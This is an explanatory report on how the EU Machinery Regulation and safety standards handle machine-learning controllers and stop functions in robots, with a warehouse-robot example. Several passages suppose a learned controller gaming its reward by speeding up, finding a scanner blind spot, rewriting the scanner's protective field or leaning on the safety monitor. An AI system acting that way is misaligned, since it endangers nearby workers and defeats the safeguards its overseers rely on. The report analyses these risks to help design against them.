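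The chapter covers only two points of section 1.2.1: control systems must withstand operating stresses and external influences, including foreseeable malicious attacks, and they must keep a log of interventions and software uploads. It does not cover the ban on hazardous changes during learning. In October, according to IBF Solutions, the Editorial Group had not yet fully approved drafts on AI-based safety functions, and the explanations on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. The guide is not legally binding, but two months before the Regulation was due to apply, manufacturers still had no advice from the Commission on how the learning ban works.

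Technical work treats corruption mainly as a matter of IT security. IBF Solutions reports that CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, is writing a standard, EN 50742, to cover sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. According to CENELEC's entry for the draft, *Safety of machinery* (2026), the standard aims to prevent accidental and intentional corruption that could lead to hazardous situations. This leaves open whether a machine's own learning counts as corruption. Stein and Sonnenburg's *Von der Schwachstelle zur Norm* (2025) says the standard should, if possible, be compatible with established IT security standards. One of the two German occupational safety institutes where they work examined various machine controls and found that in many cases the emergency stop function was surprisingly easy to corrupt remotely.

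Yet the wording of section 1.1.9 allows a broader reading. It covers accidental corruption, which needs no attacker, and the duty to protect critical data does not depend on where a change comes from. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any modification of the software or its configuration, which easily includes a change the machine makes to itself.

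Whether a change counts as accidental corruption probably depends on which data the controller changes. If the motion controller overwrites the scanner's stored field, critical data lose the value the manufacturer gave them without anyone authorising the change, which is corruption in a fairly ordinary sense. A detector that updates its own parameters as its manufacturer designed it to is harder to describe as corrupt, even if it becomes dangerous. Section 1.2.1 forbids either change if it could be hazardous, whether or not it counts as corruption.

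The choice of reading matters more for testing, because engineers who look only for intruders may overlook the controller. IFA's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung des Schutzes vor Korrumpierung* (2026), the test principles of one of those German institutes, start from a threat assessment based on the draft standard, since no harmonised standard is available yet. But they also require the manufacturer to list all internal and external interfaces, both physical and logical. That list should include any connection through which the learned controller can write to the scanner, even if nobody thinks of the controller as a threat.

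Security experts Stein and Sonnenburg point out that wear is very unlikely to disable many machines at once, but an attack on every system with the same controls could be catastrophic. A manufacturer that distributes one learned update to its whole fleet runs a similar risk even without an attacker.

### Evolution that nobody intended

The risk assessment must include hazards that, at the time of sale, are foreseeable "as an intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour. The recitals add software updates and developments foreseen at that time. Neither passage mentions unintended evolution. The maker of the learned detector intended it to raise fewer false alarms, not to miss people, so the maker might argue that it had to assess only the intended improvement.

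That argument is weak. The risk assessment must "include" the hazards of intended evolution, so this requirement adds to the general duty to identify the hazards that the machine may generate. A designer can foresee a hazard without intending it. For example, a detector that treats every press of the release button as evidence against stopping may learn not to stop when it should, and a controller rewarded only for boxes per hour may learn to speed up.

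A risk assessment cannot list changes in behaviour that nobody intended or could have foreseen, but the bans in section 1.2.1 on hazardous changes and on preventing a stop contain no foreseeability condition. However, the general principles of Annex III limit most essential requirements to hazards that exist under conditions the manufacturer foresaw or in "foreseeable abnormal situations".

Whether the requirements apply then depends largely on how specifically the hazard is described. Anyone could foresee that a moving robot might hit a person, which is why it has a scanner, even if perhaps nobody could foresee that its controller would find a blind spot by approaching shelves from the left at 1.8 m/s. Annex III defines a hazard as a potential source of injury. On that definition the requirements apply, because the source of injury is the moving robot, not the particular behaviour its controller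 learned.

A manufacturer cannot treat it as misuse either when the controller learns to get round a scanner. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use that departs from the instructions and may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The controller is not a human user, so its behaviour is a fault in the control system. The manufacturer must design against the danger from misuse and, where appropriate, also warn the user in the instructions. A warning cannot correct a control fault, because instructions to the warehouse staff do not change what the controller has learned.

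Some cases involve both predictable human behaviour and a control fault. The manufacturer has to allow for workers pressing the release button without looking, because that behaviour is readily predictable. If the detector then learns from those presses, it also has a control fault.

### When the state of the art falls short

The essential requirements are mandatory, but point 3 of the general principles allows for cases where their objectives cannot be met given the state of the art. The manufacturer must then design the machine to approach those objectives as far as possible. The Regulation does not define "state of the art".

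The objective is to protect people, with or without a learned detector, so it may be achievable even though nobody knows how to build a learned detector that never misses a person. In the warehouse, a conventional laser scanner can protect people by stopping the robot for pallets as well as people, though the robot will make fewer deliveries. The manufacturer's wish for fewer needless stops cannot be met there, but point 3 does not cover that wish.

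The clause matters more where no conventional device would work. A harvesting robot working among tall plants might stop every few centimetres if a simple scanner controlled it. Its manufacturer could argue that a camera and a trained model come as close to the objective as current technology allows. The manufacturer would still have to reduce the remaining risk as far as possible, for example by making the robot move so slowly that a collision would do little harm.

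### Can anyone verify it before sale?

On one reading, the requirements on stopping are duties of result. The manufacturer must design a machine that nothing prevents from stopping, and good intentions or thorough testing do not excuse a failure. If a controller ignored a stop command because of how its manufacturer had trained it, a market surveillance authority would not need to show that the manufacturer was careless, or even understand what happened inside the model. On this reading, EU law already prohibits a learned controller from preventing a stop, without a special rule on AI.

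No machine could meet such a duty if it were absolute, though, because brakes and relays fail too. Engineers therefore show that a dangerous failure is sufficiently unlikely. They can do this for a relay because its failure rate is roughly the same from one unit to the next, but a model that keeps learning has no fixed failure rate to measure.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that its detector misses fewer than one person in 100,000. If the detector misses a person with probability *p*, the chance that it misses nobody in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, this chance falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about 300,000. So the manufacturer needs about 300,000 encounters without a miss, in conditions that represent the customer's site. Testing a frozen model this way is expensive but conceivable. If the model changes in its first week at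 work, the test results apply to a detector that is no longer in use.

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission doubted that manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale (Taylor Wessing's *Proposal for a regulation on machinery products*, 2022, reproduces the proposal with amendments from two parliamentary committees). The final Regulation still leaves the assessment with the manufacturer. It also requires that users be able to test the safety functions where applicable, for example by moving a dummy into the robot's path every morning. Such tests may reveal that a detector has stopped working, but a few dozen a month could not reveal that its miss rate had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

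The two readings conflict less if the learned part does not affect the stop. If the scanner cuts the power directly, and a separate conventional device limits speed and load, the manufacturer can verify those parts without predicting what the controller will learn. The problem still arises if the learned model is itself the safety function. The manufacturer must then prevent every change that could be hazardous, and if it cannot identify those changes in advance, the only dependable way to comply is to freeze the model before sale.

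## When does "self-evolving behaviour" require an independent check before sale?

Freezing a model before sale makes it easier to comply with Annex III, and may also determine whether anyone outside the company has to examine the model. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour", but it does not define that behaviour. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also cover frozen models, and therefore nearly every learned safety function on the market.

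### The two entries for machine learning

Part A of Annex I lists six kinds of product that always need a check by a notified body, and two of them involve self-evolving behaviour. Item 5 covers safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Item 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind, if those systems have not been sold separately.

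Which item applies depends on the Regulation's definition of a safety component, which differs from the AI Act's. Under the Regulation, a physical or digital part, including software, is a safety component if its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function and sells it independently, if its failure would endanger people, and if the machine could run without it or with an ordinary part in its place.

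A software company that sells a learned person detector to robot makers therefore sells a safety component, and item 5 applies if the detector's behaviour is self-evolving. If a robot maker trains and builds in its own detector, the detector is not a safety component in this sense, and item 6 applies instead. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains the recitals as Parliament adopted them in April 2023, and under recital 54 a third party should assess the system in either case. A robot maker that buys a detector that has already passed such an assessment does not need another merely because it builds the detector into a robot.

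Item 6 applies to machinery "in respect only of those systems". The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), which notified bodies use as general guidance, confirm that the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the complete machine. In the warehouse robot, it would examine whether the detector recognises people and orders a stop. How far ahead the detector must recognise someone depends on the robot's speed and brakes, but the notified body can take those figures from the manufacturer. If the motion controller later drives at 2.0 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, the fault lies in a part of the robot that no outsider had to examine.

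### What the notified body examines

The manufacturer of a Part A product can choose between three procedures.

In a type-examination (module B), the notified body examines the technical documentation and a specimen of the product, and issues a certificate if the design meets the essential requirements. The manufacturer then ensures by itself that every unit matches the approved type (module C). According to the notified bodies' recommendations, a certificate lasts at most five years from issue. A notified body can issue one before 20 January 2027, but the manufacturer can use it only from that day, so a certificate issued earlier is usable for only part of its term.

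Under full quality assurance (module H), the notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's system for designing, producing and testing its products. For a learned detector, that system would presumably have to cover how the manufacturer collects training data and tests new versions, and who decides to release them.

In unit verification (module G), the notified body examines and tests each machine. This suits an integrator that builds a single installation for one warehouse.

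Type-examination suits a frozen model fairly well, because every copy has exactly the parameters that the notified body tested, while even two relays from the same production line differ slightly. A detector that keeps learning in use will come to differ from the tested specimen, and in different ways in each warehouse. Unit verification does not solve this problem, because the notified body examines the unit before it starts work. Full quality assurance may be the best fit, since an auditor can at least ask how the manufacturer limits what the detector may learn, but approving that method does not test the resulting detector.

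The holder of a type-examination certificate must also tell the notified body about changes to the approved type that may affect its compliance. It is unclear whether this duty covers changes the product makes to itself, which the manufacturer may not know about.

Few notified bodies can do this work so far, according to the Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*. The institute's own certification body is one of them. Under the notified bodies' recommendations, a body assessing items 5 and 6 must be competent to check the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but need not be a full notified body under that Act. That advice dates from 2025, before the July 2026 amendment removed most of those requirements for machinery, so it is at least partly out of date.

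Certificates issued under the old Machinery Directive remain valid until they expire, but they don't exempt a product from new requirements. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, describes a shortcut in which the manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate limited to AI safety, protection against cyberattacks, or both.

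### Part B and everything else

Two entries in Part B of Annex I matter for stop functions. One is "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", such as the warehouse robot's laser scanner. The other is logic units that ensure safety functions, such as a small safety controller that reads the signal from a light curtain and cuts the power.

Manufacturers must use one of the three procedures above if they cannot rely on standards covering every relevant requirement. This may apply even to conventional devices. The Commission told the April meeting that products in Part B may need a notified body if no suitable harmonised standard covers their digital elements. EN 50742, the standard on protection against corruption, was then still in preparation, with publication planned for October. Until the Official Journal cites it, the maker of an ordinary laser scanner may be unable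 to rely on self-assessment.

Most machines appear in neither part of Annex I. The Regulation gives their manufacturers only one procedure, internal production control (module A), in which they prepare the technical documentation, check their own production and declare conformity themselves. Conventional emergency stop devices, for example, appear in Annex II, the Regulation's indicative list of safety components, but not in Annex I. Robots as such do not appear in Annex I either. The robotics association euRobotics said the 2021 proposal still contained no "certification obligation" for robot systems.

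### Does a frozen model evolve?

The narrow reading fits the words more naturally, because a frozen detector does not evolve. Elsewhere, the Regulation treats self-evolution as happening after sale, since the risk assessment must cover hazards that may arise from it during the machine's lifecycle. Item 5 also mentions both self-evolving behaviour and machine learning, and the first phrase would add nothing if every machine-learned model counted as self-evolving.

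One reply is that the phrase was never meant as an extra condition. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024), a law professor in Oslo, points out that the Regulation predates the AI Act and describes autonomy and self-learning instead of using the term "AI". "Self-evolving" might then be a clumsy substitute for "AI". But Mahler does not clearly support either reading, and some of his points suit the narrow one. He compares self-learning to "adaptiveness", which the AI Act's definition of AI places after deployment, and he worries that behaviour a robot has taught itself could go beyond the original risk assessment. His example of a system that needs a third-party assessment is an emergency stop device using machine learning, but he does not specify whether its model is frozen.

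The best argument for the broad reading is recital 54, which explains why these systems are in Annex I. According to the recital, they have characteristics "such as data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" that may make harm more likely and more severe. A frozen detector depends on its training data as much as one that keeps learning. Its parameters are just as opaque, and engineers cannot tell from them why it missed the worker kneeling behind plastic wrap. If these are the dangers, freezing the model removes none of them. A defender of the narrow reading can answer that the recital explains why systems "with self-evolving behaviour" are on the list, but not which systems have that behaviour.

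Recital 55 offers support for both readings. It exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model can no longer learn, which supports the narrow reading. But a frozen detector does not clearly meet the second condition, because it acquired its ability to recognise people through training, not programming. The broad reading seems slightly stronger here, since the recital appears to describe ordinary, hand-written software.

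### What the drafting history shows

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered frozen models. According to euRobotics, its list included software ensuring safety functions, "including AI systems", and machinery that embedded such systems. A recital in Parltrack's *71 Amendments of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ related to 2021/0105(COD)*, a record of one MEP's proposed changes, classes AI-based safety software as high-risk whether or not it is embedded in a machine. Neither the list nor the recital depends on when the software learned. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Commission considered the risk particularly high because of the characteristics of AI and the lack of experience with it in safety functions.

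The proposal would also have abolished self-assessment for every high-risk machine on the list, as Taylor Wessing's copy shows. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, resisted this and split the list into two parts. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, complained in its *Letter to Deputy Permanent Representatives on the negotiations of the Regulation* (2022) that the number of machine types needing a third-party assessment would fall from 25 to 10. Part A of the final list has six entries.

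The MEPs also proposed narrower wording on AI. Parltrack's *Activities of Marco CAMPOMENOSI related to 2021/0105(COD)* includes a proposed recital that would have limited the rule to AI systems with "self-determining, evolving behaviour during normal operation" and exempted "conventional software" that cannot learn. Another amendment in Parltrack, from November 2021, would have put the same limit into the list itself. A frozen model does not evolve during normal operation, so this wording would have nearly settled the dispute in favour of the narrow reading.

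They are missing from the final text. In May 2022, Parliament's internal market committee still referred to AI with self-determining and evolving behaviour, as Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI-driven machines* reported. The Council adopted its position that June, and the two institutions reached a deal in December, according to European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery and repealing Directive 2006/42/EC* (2023). The ETUC letter quotes the Council's wording, which essentially became items 5 and 6.

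Supporters of the broad reading can argue that the legislators had the option of an explicit limit and did not adopt it. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the negotiators may have thought that "self-evolving" already implied the limit. The final recital 55 also drops the word "conventional" from the exemption, which now covers any software that cannot learn and only executes programmed functions. If this change supports either reading, it supports the narrow one.

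The unions' letter is also ambiguous. They objected that Parliament's definitions addressed technologies not yet available on the European market, and they preferred the Council's wording, which they considered more precise. This suggests they expected the Council's wording to reach products already on sale, most of which have frozen models. But they also reported strong support among unions for the Commission's original definition, so they may have seen that the Council's wording covered less. Their explanation is also confusing, because they criticised Parliament's definition for covering only systems developed through machine learning, although the Council's wording has the same limit.

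### Certifiers take the broad view

"Self-evolving behaviour" has no official definition, so the Danish Technological Institute uses a working one. It covers any software that uses machine learning and works from generalisations derived from data, whether the software is trained before or during operation. A manufacturer that asks the institute about a safety camera with a frozen model can therefore expect to be told that the camera needs a type-examination.

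Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, agrees, and expressly includes controllers that a developer trained by reinforcement learning and then froze. It calls its interpretation "capability-based" because it depends on whether a system can adapt, not when it learns. That is an odd argument for including a frozen model, which can no longer adapt. Intertek is more convincing when it argues that the unpredictability regulators worry about comes from machine learning itself and remains after training ends. Both organisations sell assessments and so benefit from a broad rule, which is a reason to examine their arguments closely but doesn't make them wrong.

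Manufacturers have the opposite incentive. In its comments on the proposal, euRobotics warned that certification would make it "very complex" to approve and use AI in safety-related applications. On the narrow reading, a company could avoid much of that complexity by freezing its model.

Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), who worked at two German occupational safety bodies, wrote in *Safe machines* that the proposed rules on when AI may perform safety functions now had to be reviewed to see whether they were complete, clear and verifiable. The final Regulation is less clear than the proposal about what "self-evolving" means.

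The broad reading seems somewhat more likely to prevail. According to Intertek, only a small subset of AI applications keep updating their parameters in use, so the narrow reading would exempt most learned safety functions from a rule whose stated reasons apply to them. But if a Member State penalised a manufacturer for assessing a frozen detector without an independent check, the manufacturer could fairly object that "self-evolving" is a strange description of something that never changes. Recital 14 calls for the Regulation's concepts to be defined as precisely as possible, which could weaken the authority's case.

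### Guidance that does not yet settle it

The Commission's forthcoming guide to the Regulation could at least give manufacturers and authorities a common answer. According to IBF Solutions, one of the five subgroups drafting the guide covers AI-based safety functions and software as a safety component. That subgroup's draft was not yet fully approved in October 2026 and was not among the four chapters released in November. The Commission planned to publish the complete guide by the end of the year but had not announced a date.

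Even a finished chapter would not bind a court on the meaning of "self-evolving". When the Expert Group discussed an ambiguous seat belt requirement at the April meeting, Member States warned that the guide could offer an interpretation but that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

The notified bodies have not agreed on a definition of self-evolving behaviour either. A working group on items 5 and 6 prepared the recommendations on embedded systems and on competence, which the Expert Group endorsed in November 2025, but none of the eight sheets in the May 2026 collection defines the term. Each notified body therefore has to decide for itself what the term covers, as the Danish institute has done, and two of them could give the same manufacturer different answers.

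### The warehouse robot on both readings

The dispute makes less difference for some products than the arguments suggest. The table applies both readings to the parts of the warehouse robot.

| Part of the robot | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector that keeps learning, sold separately | Notified body (Part A, item 5) | Notified body (Part A, item 5) |
| Person detector that keeps learning, built in by the robot maker | Notified body, for the detector only (Part A, item 6) | Notified body, for the detector only (Part A, item 6) |
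| Frozen person detector, sold separately | Probably Part B: notified body unless standards cover everything | Notified body (Part A, item 5) |
| Frozen person detector, built in by the robot maker | Self-assessment | Notified body, for the detector only (Part A, item 6) |
| Learned motion controller with no part in any safety function | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Frozen motion controller that has to carry out the stop | Self-assessment | Arguably notified body, for that system only (Part A, item 6) |

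A frozen detector sold separately probably needs a notified body for now, whichever reading is correct. If it falls outside Part A, it still falls under Part B as a device designed to detect people. The Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, so the detector's maker can hardly show that standards cover all the relevant requirements. A supplier that sells only the software might argue that a program is not a "device", but recital 19 refers to "digital devices" when it explains why software can be a safety component.

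The result changes if the robot maker builds the frozen detector itself. Part B has no counterpart to item 6, and the robot as a whole is not on the list. On the narrow reading, the robot maker can assess the detector without a notified body, even though an outside supplier selling the identical model would probably need one. It is hard to see a safety reason for this difference. Under recital 54, the difference should not arise for self-evolving systems, because their independent assessment is supposed to take place whether or not the component is sold separately.

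### A controller with no safety role on paper

The learned motion controller is the more troubling case. If its only task is to deliver boxes, while the laser scanner cuts the power directly and a separate device limits the speed, the controller is not a safety component, because nobody designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function and the robot cannot drive without it. Nor is it an embedded system that ensures safety functions. It therefore falls outside Annex I on both readings, even if it keeps learning, and that result is sensible in this design.

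Now suppose the manufacturer leaves out the speed limiter. The controller still officially has no safety role, but if it drives at 2.0 m/s, the machine stops too late. Whether item 6 applies then depends on what the controller actually does, because a function counts as a safety function if it carries out a protective measure. Unlike the definition of a safety component, item 6 does not refer to what the manufacturer designed or intended the system to do.

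If the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on the controller to stay below about 1.64 m/s, staying below that speed is arguably a protective measure and the controller performs a safety function. The same reasoning applies if the designer lets the controller choose the scanner's protective field, because the protective stop works at full speed only with the long field. It applies most clearly if the stop command passes through the controller, which then has to carry out the stop. In each of these designs, a controller that keeps learning would need assessment by a notified body on either reading.

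A manufacturer that recognises such a dependence can remove it or bring in a notified body. One that overlooks it will treat the controller as ordinary software and assess the robot before sale without a notified body, which might well have noticed the problem. The manufacturer would still breach Annex III if the robot could not stop safely, but an authority might discover this only after an accident.

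### How the list can change

The Commission can amend Annex I by delegated act to add a category, remove one, or move one between Part A and Part B. It could therefore end the dispute over frozen models by adding a category that names them. It could also add learned motion controllers.

The Commission must first assess how serious a risk the category presents, combining the probability of harm with its severity. The criteria include the nature of the hazard, how many people it could affect, how often and how long they are exposed, whether they could avoid the harm, and whether an injury would be reversible. For safety components, the Commission also considers how likely a failure is to have serious consequences.

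A category that presents a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if at least one of four further conditions applies:

- no harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant requirements;
- similar serious or fatal accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after the manufacturer's protective measures;
- manufacturers repeatedly misapply the standards, and market surveillance has not led to major improvements;
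- existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new type of machine or technology.

Otherwise it belongs in Part B. Learned safety functions currently meet the condition on missing standards and probably the condition on uncertain methods, whether or not the model is frozen. As standards appear and methods improve, the case for keeping them in Part A will weaken, and manufacturers could ask the Commission to move them to Part B.

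The Commission must also consider past harm, defects found by market surveillance, known accidents and serious "close calls", and at least four years of accident data. Member States had to supply their first data by 20 July 2025 and must supply more every five years. A Member State concerned about a category can require the Commission to assess it immediately. In a statement in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Commission promised to pay particular attention to products that cause many accidents and deaths.

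This emphasis favours action on familiar machines. A press that crushes hands every year shows up clearly in the statistics, but an accident caused by a learned controller shortening a scanner's field may be recorded only as a collision with a vehicle. At the April meeting, the research institute CSIL, which is analysing accident data for the Commission, reported that national figures were inconsistent and gave limited detail. CSIL could not use the European Injury Database because the database's structure was incompatible, so the analysis concentrates on accidents at work and would probably miss a robotic mower that injures someone in a private garden. Participants asked for investigations into the root cause of each accident, in particular whether the machine was at fault. For a learned controller, investigators would also need to know what it had learned by the time of the accident.

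## How do safety standards keep the stop function independent of the controller?

Safety engineers dealt with unreliable control software long before it was built with machine learning. They put the stop function in a separate safety channel made of a few simple, tested parts that can cut the power or force a stop whatever the main controller commands. Because the stop does not depend on the main controller, that controller can be as complicated as its maker likes.

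Schneider and colleagues call such a channel the last layer of defence. The other layers, which may use AI, should ideally work well enough that the robot never needs it.

### One stop, from sensor to motor

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides a stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. For example, when a person reaches through a light curtain in front of a robot arm, the curtain switches off its two output signals. An input module compares the signals and passes the result to a safety controller, a small computer that runs only the safety program and constantly checks itself.

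The safety controller then cuts the current to two contactors, heavy switches that spring open when that current stops. The motors lose power and the brakes close. The contactors are wired in series in the motor circuit, so if one welds shut, the other still breaks the circuit. The safety controller monitors both and blocks a restart if either has failed to open.

The motion controller has no part in this. Even if it keeps commanding full speed, the motors receive no power. A cut wire or a power failure also stops the arm, because the contactors need current to stay closed.

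This design prevents a learned controller from ignoring a stop command. It prevents the controller from changing a safety setting only if the controller cannot write to the scanner or the safety program. If the sensor is itself a learned detector, the channel will follow the detector's output, even when that output does not call for a stop.

A mobile robot also loses time whenever a simple safeguard stops it. Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that a traditional safeguard stops the robot, whereas a more sophisticated one might steer it round a person in its path.

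### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In category 0, the power goes off immediately. In category 1, the motors brake the machine under power, and the power goes off once the machine has stopped. In category 2, the machine stops but the power stays on.

A Category 1 stop is often gentler and quicker than cutting the power immediately, but it may involve the main controller in braking. A common safeguard is a timer in the safety channel that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the controller has braked.

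The warehouse robot in the earlier example needs 0.86 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. If the timer allows the controller half a second and the controller does not respond to the stop request, the robot travels another 0.75 m before the brakes engage, for a total of 1.61 m. It could then hit a person at the edge of the 1.0 m scanner field. The designer must either lengthen the field or have the safety channel check that the robot is slowing down.

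IEC 60204-1 and ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, require an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, so it has to end with the power off. ISO 13849-1, the main standard on the safety-related parts of control systems, has an annex that links the standard's clauses to the legal requirements. In the Slovak edition, *STN EN ISO 13849-1* (Úrad pre normalizáciu, metrológiu a skúšobníctvo Slovenskej republiky, 2023), the annex also matches the requirement on normal stops to categories 0 and 1, and matches the requirement on operational stops to category 2.

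### How reliable the channel must be

Every part of the channel can fail, so the standards limit how often failures may occur. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a to e. IEC 62061, a parallel standard, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) 1 to 3. The rates below are from the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, as reproduced by Certifico, an Italian publisher of safety software.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure in continuous use | Approximate SIL |
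|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | More than 1,140 years | 3 |

A dangerous failure is one that leaves the machine unable to stop when it should. It hurts someone only if a person needs the stop before anyone notices the fault.

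The level a function needs depends on the risk. In a matrix from Pilz, a maker of safety controls, the designer scores how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is and whether they could avoid it. The worst combinations, where someone could die, require level e or SIL 3. If the injury would need only first aid, the matrix requires at most level c.

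Suppose the warehouse robot's protective stop needs level d. It has three subsystems, and the stop fails if any one of them fails, so their failure rates add up:

- scanner: 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
- safety controller: 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
- contactors and brakes: 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
- total: 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The total is within the band for level d. At that rate, a single robot in continuous use would have one dangerous failure in about 190 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have about five a year. If the designer adds a wireless link with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the total rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the function drops to level c, even though each subsystem's rate is within the band for level d.

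Real channels can perform much better. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop whose three subsystems have rates of about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹, 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, well within level e.

A low total is not enough for level d. As Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, explain, the level also depends on the design of the channel and its software:

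- Each subsystem must reach at least level d by itself.
- The architecture must suit the level. Designers often choose category 3, in which no single fault disables the stop. (These categories describe the circuit and have nothing to do with the stop categories.)
- The parts must last long enough on average before a dangerous failure, and the channel must detect a sufficient share of such failures.
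- In a channel with redundant parts, one cause, such as heat or a voltage surge, must not easily disable them all. The standard has a checklist for this, on which the design needs at least 65 points out of 100.
- The manufacturer must develop the safety software by a controlled process and guard against systematic faults, which are mistakes in the design that every copy shares.

Software needs particular care because, as Adler and Klaes explain, the numerical failure-rate targets apply only to random hardware faults, such as a relay that wears out. Safety standards treat every software fault as systematic and prescribe development methods instead of a failure rate. The total of 6 × 10⁻⁷ therefore does not include the risk of a programming mistake, and it does not show that a 1.0 m scanner field is long enough for the robot's speed.

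### A speed limit the controller cannot change

A reliable stop function doesn't help if the robot is moving too fast to stop in time. The usual remedy is a runtime monitor, a device that takes measurements while the machine is running and intervenes when a value leaves its permitted range. The simplest is a speed limiter in the safety channel, which has its own speed sensors and triggers a stop if the robot exceeds the limit, even if this means delivering fewer boxes.

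In the warehouse, the scanner field protects people up to about 1.64 m/s, but the speed limit has to be lower than that. If the limiter takes 0.1 s to react and the robot can accelerate at 1 m/s², the robot may gain 0.1 m/s before it starts to brake. A limit of 1.5 m/s leaves room for this. The safety controller can also select the scanner field based on the speed it measures, so that a high speed always gets a long field and the learned controller cannot influence the choice.

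A limiter responds only to what it measures. At 1.5 m/s with a heavy load, the robot in the earlier example overshoots the field by 5 cm, but a device that measures only speed does not trigger. It would have to measure the load too, or the manufacturer would have to set the speed limit for the heaviest load and the most slippery floor. If the sensors count wheel turns, their speed readings are wrong when the wheels slip. A speed limiter also cannot detect that the robot is approaching people from an angle the scanner does not cover.

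More sophisticated monitors estimate the time to a collision from the movements of the robot and the people nearby. They let the robot move faster when nobody is close, but they depend on more assumptions. Adler and Klaes warn that a function that works as specified may still be unsafe in a situation its designers did not foresee, such as a cyclist crossing a works yard.

A learned controller can also come to rely on the monitor. If hard braking at the limit reduces its reward only slightly, the controller may learn to reach that limit thousands of times a day. The safety channel then becomes part of normal operation, which wears out contactors and brakes whose failure rates the designer calculated for a certain number of stops.

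### Robot arms and driverless trucks

General standards do not specify which safety functions a particular machine needs. ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025, specifies them for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which is roughly the responsibility of the arm's manufacturer, and Part 2 covers the complete application, which is roughly that of the system integrator.

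The standard offers several ways for people and robots to share a space. The robot can stand still under monitoring while someone is near, or a person can guide it by hand. It can slow down and stop as a person approaches (speed and separation monitoring). Or the designer can limit its force and speed so that a collision does not injure anyone. With this last method, protection does not depend on detecting the person in time, as long as a learned controller cannot change the limits.

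ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many robots that carry goods in warehouses. A truck's detection system must be able to stop it before it hits a person standing still in its path. The 1.0 m scanner field is also sized for a person standing still, but ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s. At 1.5 m/s, the robot takes 0.95 s to stop, and a person walking towards it covers 1.52 m in that time. The scanner would therefore have to detect the person from about 2.4 m away.

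ISO is also drafting a standard for other mobile robots in industrial workplaces. It does not cover driverless trucks, which fall under ISO 3691-4, or robots that have to balance, which fall under another draft, ISO 25785-1.

### When people defeat the safeguards

Workers have long bypassed safeguards that slow them down. For researchers studying learned controllers, this is the closest thing to a historical record of how a capable agent under pressure to produce responds to a safety device that gets in its way.

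The best figures on tampering with protective devices come from Germany. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines. They found that people had tampered with more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, according to *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, a later survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV).

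The later survey ran online from 2020 to 2022 and covered all industries. The 839 respondents were mostly safety specialists, recruited through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media. On average, they estimated that people defeated protective devices on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily for a particular task and 10% permanently. The respondents were volunteers who may well have taken part because they had seen the problem, so the true share could be lower.

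Most survey respondents (63.3%) named troubleshooting as one of the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, and about half named setting up and repair. Workers need to watch the machine move during these tasks, but the safeguard stops it. People defeat movable guards, such as doors with a switch, most often. Of the respondents, 45.4% said this happens often or constantly, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

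Half the respondents knew of a case of tampering that a manager had been aware of. Where managers tolerated tampering, an estimated 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and accidents caused by tampering were about twice as common.

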